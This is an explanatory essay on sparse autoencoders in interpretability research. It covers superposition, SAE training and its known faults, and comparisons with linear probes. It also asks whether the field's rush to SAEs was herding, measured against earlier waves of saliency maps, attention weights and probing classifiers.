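# Herding in interpretability research: the rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders

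## What sparse autoencoders are, and what counts as herding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to rewrite that activity as a short list of recognisable concepts. Between 2023 and 2025 it became the dominant tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023), and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (4 October 2023), started the trend. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on large commercial models, and Google DeepMind trained them on its Gemma 2 models. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that SAEs had done worse than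 a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests. They set fundamental SAE research aside for the time being and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Many researchers moved on, though Anthropic still used an SAE in 2026 to examine its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Did so many people work on SAEs because of the evidence, or because others were working on them? And was the effort wasted in either case?

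### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list at a given layer is called the activation. In current models it has thousands of entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. In some layers each entry belongs to one neuron. Most of these neurons don't stand for a single thing, though researchers had hoped they would. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

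Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". They provisionally assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that networks exploit this to store more features than they have neurons, by letting the directions overlap. This hypothesis is called superposition.

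*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with colours. A network with two neurons must store three features: red, green and blue. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. We read a colour back by taking the dot product of the activation with that colour's arrow. Pure red reads as 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. The two −0.5s are interference, which occurs because the directions overlap. A ReLU, the standard operation that sets negative numbers to zero, removes them and makes the reading exact.

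The scheme becomes less reliable when more than one colour is present. Red and green together, each at strength 1, give readings of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the right two colours appear at half strength. All three at full strength add up to (0, 0), so white looks the same as black. A dark red, at one third strength, lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. But if at most two colours are ever present, each point matches only one combination of colours. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

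Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave a toy network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, and the researchers say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks.

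### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, then it may be possible to recover the directions from the activations alone, by looking for a set of directions from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

h = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x' = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation. The encoder subtracts an offset b_D, multiplies by a matrix W_E, adds a second offset b_E and applies f, which in the basic version is the ReLU. The result, h, is a much longer list than x. Each entry in h is a latent, or candidate feature, and its value is how strongly that latent is active. The decoder multiplies h by W_D and adds b_D back to give the reconstruction, x'. Each column of W_D is the direction for one latent. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's summary of the October 2023 paper, describes how the researchers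 split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x'‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries of h and multiplies the sum by λ, a number the researcher picks, so that every active latent costs something. (Later variants change f, or fix the number of active latents directly.)

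Take an SAE that has already found the three colour directions. They form the rows of W_E and the columns of W_D. Let b_D = (0.2, 0.1), let every entry of b_E be −0.1, and let λ = 0.2. The activation x = (1.2, 0.1) comes in:

1. Subtracting b_D gives (1, 0).
2. Multiplying by W_E gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), the three colour readings.
3. Adding b_E gives (0.9, −0.6, −0.6).
4. The ReLU leaves h = (0.9, 0, 0). Only the red latent is active.
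5. The decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) + (0.2, 0.1) = (1.1, 0.1).

The reconstruction is slightly off, with a squared error of 0.01. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the loss is 0.19. If the red latent had been exactly 1, the reconstruction would have been perfect, but the loss would have been higher, at 0.20. This loss therefore favours an SAE that understates how much red there is. Shu and colleagues list this shrinkage among the known faults of the basic design.

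The penalty is needed because an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding the network's features. An SAE with four latents for right, left, up and down rebuilds every point in the plane exactly, so on reconstruction alone it is as good as the colour SAE, even though its latents have nothing to do with colour. The penalty favours the colour SAE, which can rebuild pure green with one latent at strength 1, while the four-direction SAE needs 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up, a total of 1.37. The bet behind SAEs is that the most compact description of the activations is also the one made of the network's own features.

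The two terms of the loss conflict, and no value of λ removes the tradeoff. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active, which makes h easier to read but loses information. Lowering it improves the reconstruction, but h then fills up with small entries that are hard to interpret.

A less obvious problem, called absorption, is that the sparsity penalty can favour the wrong answer even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a construction by Chanin and colleagues. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the first. An SAE that represents both features separately has a latent for each, and both are active on *short*, for a penalty of 2. Now add the S direction to the latent for *short* and switch the S latent off on that word. The reconstruction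 stays the same, but the penalty drops to 1 (or to about 1.4 if the columns of W_D must have length one, as they usually must). The S latent now looks like a detector of words that start with S, but it misses *short*. The construction doesn't prove that a trained SAE will learn this solution, but Chanin and colleagues found a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small DeepMind model, where a latent tracked words beginning with S fairly well but stayed at zero on *short*.

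### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has labels for the inside of a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE the way they can check a classifier of cat pictures against labeled pictures. Smith and colleagues said a core reason for their project was that, without a list of true features to compare against, it was unclear how well SAEs worked.

The first difficulty is defining a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein shapes may rely on some chemical structure that no human has yet noticed. They tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it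 doesn't help researchers tell whether a particular SAE latent is a real feature.

Researchers fall back on proxy metrics that are easy to compute, such as how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces, or how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than recovery of the true structure, which researchers can check directly only on synthetic data.

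In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic data from sparse combinations of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on it. Three of the four SAE designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. The best design found 43 per cent. These percentages may not transfer to real features, which are presumably related to one another in ways that the random directions were not. The more worrying result is that an SAE could reproduce most of the variation in the data while missing most of the directions that generated it.

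Board games come closest to providing an answer key for what a trained network has learnt, because the moves determine where every piece stands. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on networks that had learnt to predict chess moves from transcripts, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1. SAEs trained on an untrained network scored 0.01, so the method was detecting something the network had learnt. Simple classifiers with access to labelled positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs also missed some of the available information.

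SAEs also do not agree perfectly with one another. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two small SAEs on the same network from different random starting points, and 94 per cent of the latents in one closely matched a latent in the other. They then trained another SAE on the decoder columns of a large one, and it explained about 55 per cent of the variation in those columns using about four active components per column. Many latents therefore seem to be combinations of smaller components. SAEs of different sizes give different lists of latents, and the loss does not show which list is the network's own.

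### Linear probes and steering

Without a ground truth to check SAEs against, researchers can test whether they are useful by comparing them with other methods for the same job. The main alternative is the linear probe. To build one, researchers collect activations from inputs that have a property and inputs that lack it, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a classifier of the form w·x + b, with one weight for each entry of the activation plus a constant. A positive result means the probe classifies the input as having the property. The weights form a direction, so the probe in effect measures how far an activation points that way. A cruder version skips the fitting and sets w to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Probes take little compute, but researchers must know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A successful probe also shows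 only that the information is present, not that the network uses it; Shi and colleagues note that linear classifiers can read off many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. An SAE needs no labels and can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. When the concept is already known, though, researchers can compare the two methods directly by checking whether the best latent, or a handful of latents, detects it as well as a probe does.

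Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. The activation x becomes x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can be a column of an SAE's decoder or can come from labelled examples, so the two methods can again be compared directly. Shi and colleagues describe a case from November 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of a set of 129 two-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when researchers added a harmful intent to the questions, and rose to 93 per cent when they steered against a single latent associated with refusal. Strong steering can damage the model's other abilities, so a fair test has to try several strengths and measure the damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a further problem specific to SAEs. Editing h, decoding it and replacing x with the result also discards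 whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the loss. Keeping x and adding only the change, W_D(h_new − h), avoids this.

### Three reasons for a crowd

Herding means choosing a research direction because others have chosen it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. A method's popularity is not enough to show herding, because researchers also converge when they share incentives or good evidence.

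Researchers may have converged on SAEs because they saw the same evidence. In 2023 they could find the argument from superposition to sparse dictionaries persuasive without looking at what other groups were doing. Cunningham and colleagues and the Anthropic team published within weeks of each other, which looks more like two groups following the same lead than one copying the other. The evidence at that stage suggested that SAEs were promising, not that they were already useful. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform everything else in interpretability. Even a modest chance of such a large benefit can justify a lot of work by many people.

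Incentives can draw many people to a method they have no particular faith in, without any of them misjudging it. A student may suspect that SAEs are overrated and still choose them because the software exists, a supervisor has a project ready and reviewers will be familiar with the topic. The line between this and herding is blurred, because some of these incentives, such as free tools and knowledgeable reviewers, exist only where many people already work.

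Imitation is the case that deserves the name. A newcomer who cannot yet judge the method sees that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all work on it and infers that they must know something. That can be quite sensible for the newcomer. The trouble is collective: a person who joins on those grounds adds effort but no new judgement, and the next newcomer, counting heads, takes the addition for a further vote in favour. (Economists have formal models of such information cascades.)

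The timing of entry is one clue to whether researchers were following evidence, incentives or each other. People who follow evidence should arrive after results that they can check, people who follow incentives after tools and funding, and imitators after a famous laboratory commits itself, whatever it found. This clue is weaker for SAEs because a single event often combined all three. When DeepMind released more than 400 trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, it supplied data, a free tool and an endorsement in the same week. Interviewers could learn more by asking researchers in private what they would work on if every method had equally good tools and job prospects. Those who came for the incentives would name something else, and those who had imitated would struggle to give a reason beyond naming other people who had made the same choice.

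Researchers' responses to negative results are better evidence of herding. Someone who follows evidence should judge a negative result by its quality, whoever published it, whereas an imitator waits for leading researchers to change course. Some people in the field did follow their data against their hopes. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the team compared them with a strong baseline, a simpler method, and how this discouraged the team, who had wanted SAEs to win. It is harder to establish whether the rest of the field waited for its leaders. In the DeepMind post, Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to change their course, and that parallel negative findings were decisive, including those of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Researchers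 may leave suddenly because enough evidence has accumulated or because they are following a leader. These explanations are especially hard to separate here because some of the prestigious researchers also produced the evidence, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda coauthoring both the DeepMind post and the Kantamneni paper.

If shared evidence had led researchers to choose SAEs over simpler tools, we would expect to find comparisons that the simpler tools had lost. Most comparisons came in late 2024 and 2025, after many researchers had already taken up SAEs, and the simpler tools often won. So the evidence that researchers shared in 2023 and 2024 cannot have been evidence that SAEs worked better than a linear probe. Imitation and incentives remain possible explanations, but so does an honest gamble, since someone who hopes to read out all the concepts a network uses has no reason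 to wait until SAEs beat a probe at detecting one of them.

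## Earlier waves of interpretability methods, 2013 to 2022

Saliency maps, attention weights and probing classifiers became popular in the 2010s before anyone had tested them hard, much as SAEs did later. Researchers adopted them because they were easy to apply and gave readable results, and several years passed before fairly simple control experiments showed how far to trust them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents today's field as growing out of these earlier attempts, so the precedents were fairly well known.

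### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the simplest case, a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the score for "dog" is 3 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, the first pixel plainly matters more. A neural network is not a simple sum, but close to any particular image its score behaves roughly like one, and the weights in that sum are the derivatives of the score. The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is therefore

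M_ij = max_c |∂S/∂I_ijc|

where S is the class score and I_ijc is the pixel's value in colour channel c. A bright spot on the map is a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

The method needed one backward pass through the network and no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. Simonyan and colleagues also used it to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where the task was to draw a box around the object, and got an error of 46.4 per cent. The winner's error was 29.9 per cent, but the method still did better than the group's 2012 entry, which had learnt from labelled boxes and got 50.0 per cent.

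The raw maps were noisy, and other researchers spent the next few years cleaning them up. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients during backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM works on a late layer instead of pixels and gives a coarse heatmap. Researchers compared these variants largely by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, quotes SmoothGrad's inventors explaining that they did so because they had no ground truth to measure the maps against.

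Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, got round this problem by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps at each step. A network with random weights has learnt nothing about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised a bird should change as the weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and from a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even after all the trained weights had been replaced.

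In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network did no better than chance on new digits, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. The researchers give a hypothetical example with CT scans. If an explanation looks the same after the diagnoses have been assigned at random, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

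The failed maps had looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a classic image-processing tool that involves no trained model. Integrated Gradients, a middle case, multiplies gradients by pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit shows up even when the gradients are noise. Randomising just the top layers scrambled the signs of the values, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss the change.

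These tests came nearly five years after the first saliency paper. One warning came in 2016, when Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that some of the maps hardly depended on which neuron they were supposed to explain. Vedaldi had coauthored the first saliency paper. Meanwhile, researchers were using saliency methods in medical imaging, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites nine such papers from 2016 to 2019. It also describes a 2017 experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, and a 2020 experiment in which the maps helped only slightly.

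The test caught on quickly, and by May 2019 another group had published *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). Later work softened the conclusions about individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome depends on the images. They recomputed the maps for images that combined several objects, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Adebayo and colleagues had presented their own work as a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

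Textbooks, including *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still cover gradient maps and Grad-CAM. Weight randomisation has become a routine check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the standard evaluations, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model. An attribution method can also help an engineer without faithfully explaining the model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that Zeiler and Fergus used one in 2013 to find a record-setting ImageNet classifier. Their method was the forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. According to theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite, both methods are insensitive to the model's weights under certain conditions.

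### Attention weights

The second wave came from language processing. Many text classifiers of the mid-2010s computed a list of numbers h_t for each word and made their prediction from a weighted average, h_α = Σ α_t h_t. The weights α_t, called attention, are positive and add up to one. Extracting them takes no extra computation, and colouring each word by its weight seems to show which words determined the prediction. From 2015 on, many papers presented such coloured text as an explanation.

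Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, knew of no formal evaluation of this assumption, which one of them had helped spread in earlier work. They first checked whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. For their main type of model, average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that put it on "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006.

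Their explanation was that h_t reflects more than one word. The recurrent networks they tested read the sentence in both directions, so the list of numbers at "waste" also carries information about the neighbouring words. In simpler models that process each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. There were also exceptions among the recurrent networks. When one of them had detected diabetes in a hospital record, moving the attention elsewhere did change the answer, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

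The reply came six months later. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak agreement with gradients but not the experiment with swapped weights. They gave four reasons to doubt it:

- Some of the datasets did not need attention. On a set of news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learnt attention. Swapping weights that do nothing proves little.
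- Attention weights vary anyway between training runs with different random seeds, and on some data this ordinary variation was already large.
- Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for every text. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one model to produce misleading weights across a whole dataset, it could still do so, but the weights strayed less far from the originals.
- The misleading weights were mostly worse as a guide to which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the misleading ones.

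The two sides also disagreed about what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one, which describes what produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some users only want a plausible one, and that several plausible explanations can coexist. They conceded that researchers looking for the one true explanation of a model's decision should hesitate to rely on attention weights.

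Researchers did not settle whether attention faithfully explains a model's predictions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reviews further tests with conflicting results, and Chaszczewicz describes the debate as still open in 2022. Other researchers redesigned attention to make it more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions two researchers who questioned the need for this, since saliency measures already existed, though those had themselves been criticized in 2018. More recently, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends attention visualizations as a source of hypotheses, not as faithful explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain legal predictions, but tests the explanations by deleting the most-attended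 sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Probing classifiers

Around 2016, several groups began training probes on the intermediate layers of neural networks. Probes gave an accuracy score rather than an image, and two of the pioneers compared them to thermometers. High accuracy at telling nouns from verbs, for example, seemed to show that the network represented grammar. But a probe is itself trained, and with enough capacity it can learn to work out the answer from information that the network merely passes along, such as the identity of the word.

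In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving probes a nonsense task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags and kept it fixed, so "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. No language model represents these invented tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on the nonsense task from accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

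On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on real tags and 92.8 per cent on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of only 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26.0. The larger probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising random tags, although the linear probe memorised many of them too. The control could also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6, which suggested that grammar was represented mainly in the first. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0.

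*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) builds on Hewitt and Liang's code to develop a measure that needs less tuning of the probe. Control tasks remain in use, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Of the three methods, probing fared best, and the linear probe later became the baseline that SAEs had to beat.

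| Method | Appeal | Control experiment | Time from early use to test | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Quick, readable pictures | Randomise the weights or labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | December 2013 to October 2018 | Plain gradients, Grad-CAM, the test itself |
| Attention weights | Free with the model | Change the weights, watch the prediction (Jain and Wallace) | About 2015 to February 2019 | A source of hypotheses |
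| Probing classifiers | Cheap, gives a number | Train on random word labels (Hewitt and Liang) | About 2016 to September 2019 | Linear probes, control tasks |

### Why the waves repeat

The researcher Zach Furman has offered an explanation that covers saliency maps, the study of single neurons and SAEs. He argues that most of machine learning can tolerate sloppy methods because it has public benchmarks. If a new image classifier is bad, researchers can see this at once from its ImageNet accuracy, and they drop it. Interpretability has no score for whether a network's insides now make sense, so a bad idea can persist for years on the strength of attractive examples. Researchers who bring over habits from benchmarked fields lose the check that made those habits tolerable. As a warning, Furman cites a study that applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simple, fully understood computer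 chip and got plausible results that missed how the chip works. He admits that his account is a bit harsh and that SAEs may still hold promise.

The delays fit his account well. None of the control experiments depended on a later invention. Anyone who could draw a saliency map in 2014 could have scrambled the network's weights and drawn it again, but the field had no leaderboard that required such checks. Vedaldi and a researcher who co-wrote the attention critique each published evidence against a practice they had earlier promoted, so the delays do not show that researchers were protecting their favourite methods.

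The weaker part of the argument is the idea that a score would have helped. Saliency maps had one in 2013, the localisation contest, but it rewarded finding the object, and a map that merely traces outlines might do respectably at that. Probes had accuracy, which was exactly the number that misled people. Chaszczewicz adds the case of methods for explaining networks that work on graphs, such as molecules or social networks. Their inventors tested them from the start, in 2019, on artificial graphs with known patterns planted in them, and she finds that the same roadblocks appeared anyway. A useful score has to get worse when the explanation is false. Furman could accept this, since he values benchmarks for their tie to ground truth, but it makes the missing scoreboard much harder to supply. (Whether anyone can build one is in dispute.)

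Leavitt and Morcos had blamed researchers' habits five years before the SAE reversal. They argued that researchers relied on intuition and striking pictures, and seldom stated what result would prove them wrong. This explains why researchers did not run easy tests unprompted, which Furman's account leaves out. It also suggests that a field can improve without a leaderboard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that responded to human emotions. The embarrassing result contributed to a wider re-examination of statistics in neuroscience. The paper proposes a comparable rule for interpretability, under which researchers would also run every method on a randomised network and count only what exceeds the result there.

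The test results were also too mixed to call these methods "debunked". Two of the saliency methods failed the weight randomisation test and two others passed, control tasks separated good probes from bad ones, and the attention dispute ended without a clear winner. No method disappeared. If SAEs follow these precedents, researchers will probably use them more narrowly and have a better idea of which versions to trust.

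SAEs did differ from the earlier methods in being tested sooner. The critical study by Kantamneni and colleagues came about seventeen months after the first of the two autumn 2023 papers, less than half the time it took for attention weights or saliency maps to be tested. Kantamneni and colleagues place their work in the line of Adebayo's and mention that another group had just tried SAEs on randomised networks.

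## From old sparse coding to the two papers of autumn 2023

Sparse autoencoders were at least twelve years old when language-model researchers took them up in 2023. They build on sparse coding, an older idea from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex represents each scene with a few elements from a large set, and they used a computer to work out what such a set might look like. Engineers call the set a dictionary and the process of finding it "dictionary learning". A sparse autoencoder's decoder is such a dictionary.

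### Dictionaries before language models

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, is a classic algorithm for dictionary learning. It represents each data point using at most k dictionary elements and alternates between two steps. First it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the elements that best rebuild each data point. Then it adjusts the elements one at a time to reduce the remaining error. The search is slow because the algorithm repeats it for every data point. An autoencoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication, which chooses elements more crudely but can handle billions of data points.

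*Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) credits the first sparse autoencoders to Andrew Ng. In his 2011 course notes, Ng set a target for the average activity of each latent in an ordinary autoencoder and penalised departures from it. A latent can meet such a target without ever being off. With a target of 0.5 over four inputs, for example, it can be fully on for two and off for two, or it can sit at 0.5 on all four. In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed a more direct rule, which keeps the k most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

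In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They trained an autoencoder with 1,000 latents on the 300-number vectors of 15,000 common words. To close Ng's loophole, they added a penalty of z(1 − z) for each latent's value z. This penalty is zero when the latent is fully on or off and largest halfway between. In the original vectors, one of the entries most active for "internet" was also high for "nhl", "writer" and "soccer". After training, the top latents for "internet" grouped it with words like "youtube" and "twitter", or "wireless" and "broadband".

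Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty, the λ‖h‖₁ term of the basic SAE, but preferred their own penalty because L1 gave coherent latents only at settings that made reconstruction poor. Both 2023 teams used L1. To test readability, the 2017 team asked crowd workers to pick the word that did not belong in a group. They then used the sparse vectors in ordinary language-processing tasks, where the vectors did better than popular existing ones. The 2023 papers included no equivalent of this second test.

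By 2021 Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues could name only two earlier works that had learnt sparse dictionaries from pretrained models. Few researchers had a reason to combine the method with such models, though both were available.

### Superposition supplies the reason

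In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a reason to look for more features than a model has dimensions. If superposition is real, a method that finds at most one direction per dimension must miss some features. A sparse dictionary can have many more features than dimensions, though Yun's had fewer.

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, use sparse coding to find the overlapping directions afterwards, or combine the two. They expected all three to be very difficult in large models. They imagined that sparse coding would require breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of pieces of text into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

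Anthropic pursued all three. The first failed for a reason that Bricken and colleagues explain with a small example. Suppose a text contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next word. A network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word.

- If the neuron responds only to A, the network is certain when it is on and has to guess among three words when it is off. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
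- If the neuron responds to A and B, the network always guesses between two words. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even without superposition. The team also trained networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons still had mixed meanings.

Meanwhile Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had tested the second approach at the AI start-up Conjecture. They made artificial activations by mixing a few random feature directions at a time, with twice as many directions as dimensions. To their slight surprise, a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered almost all the directions. The method still worked when they varied the penalty nearly tenfold, and a dictionary up to eight times too large did little harm.

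Results on a small six-layer language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained different features, which should not happen if they have all found the true ones. Sharkey and colleagues very tentatively estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension, compared with two in the artificial data. If that was anywhere near right, the artificial test had been far too easy. (In the 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAE designs failed at 32 per dimension.) They also warned that extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it, and said that networks without superposition looked increasingly attractive. Sharkey later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because many readers had given it too much weight, and he strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

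The interim report directly influenced both papers of autumn 2023. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication from June 2023, supplied an open version. It mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the result. Bricken had commented on the interim report, and Sharkey later supervised the Cunningham project. The agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would have been, although the teams studied different models and mostly different parts of them.

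### Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023

The first of the two papers lists Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that also lists the paper as its own. Ewart had a second affiliation with the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Cunningham with MATS, a mentorship programme for newcomers to AI safety research. A forum comment also places Cunningham's work in a 2023 MATS cohort, and the paper's acknowledgements include the programme. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post, instead places the first team at Conjecture, probably because of Sharkey's earlier report, and says that the two teams invented SAEs in 2023. Everyone on the second paper's team worked at Anthropic.

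Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. This list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, and the SAEs in their main comparison had 1,024 latents. Training one took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so people outside the large companies could afford to do similar research.

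They also had a new way to score the results. Earlier in 2023 OpenAI researchers had shown that a language model could write and test descriptions of neurons, and the team applied this to latents:

1. They took short fragments of text on which a latent was most active, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and asked for a description of what the latent responds to.
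2. They gave the description to GPT-3.5 and had it predict the latent's activation on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
3. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations was the latent's score.

Researchers no longer had to read thousands of latents by hand, which probably helps explain why the method spread in 2023 rather than after 2017. The scores were modest. The first five latents in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, included one for words beginning with "w" (0.55), one for parts of people's names (0.33) and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11, lower than an uninformative description would score).

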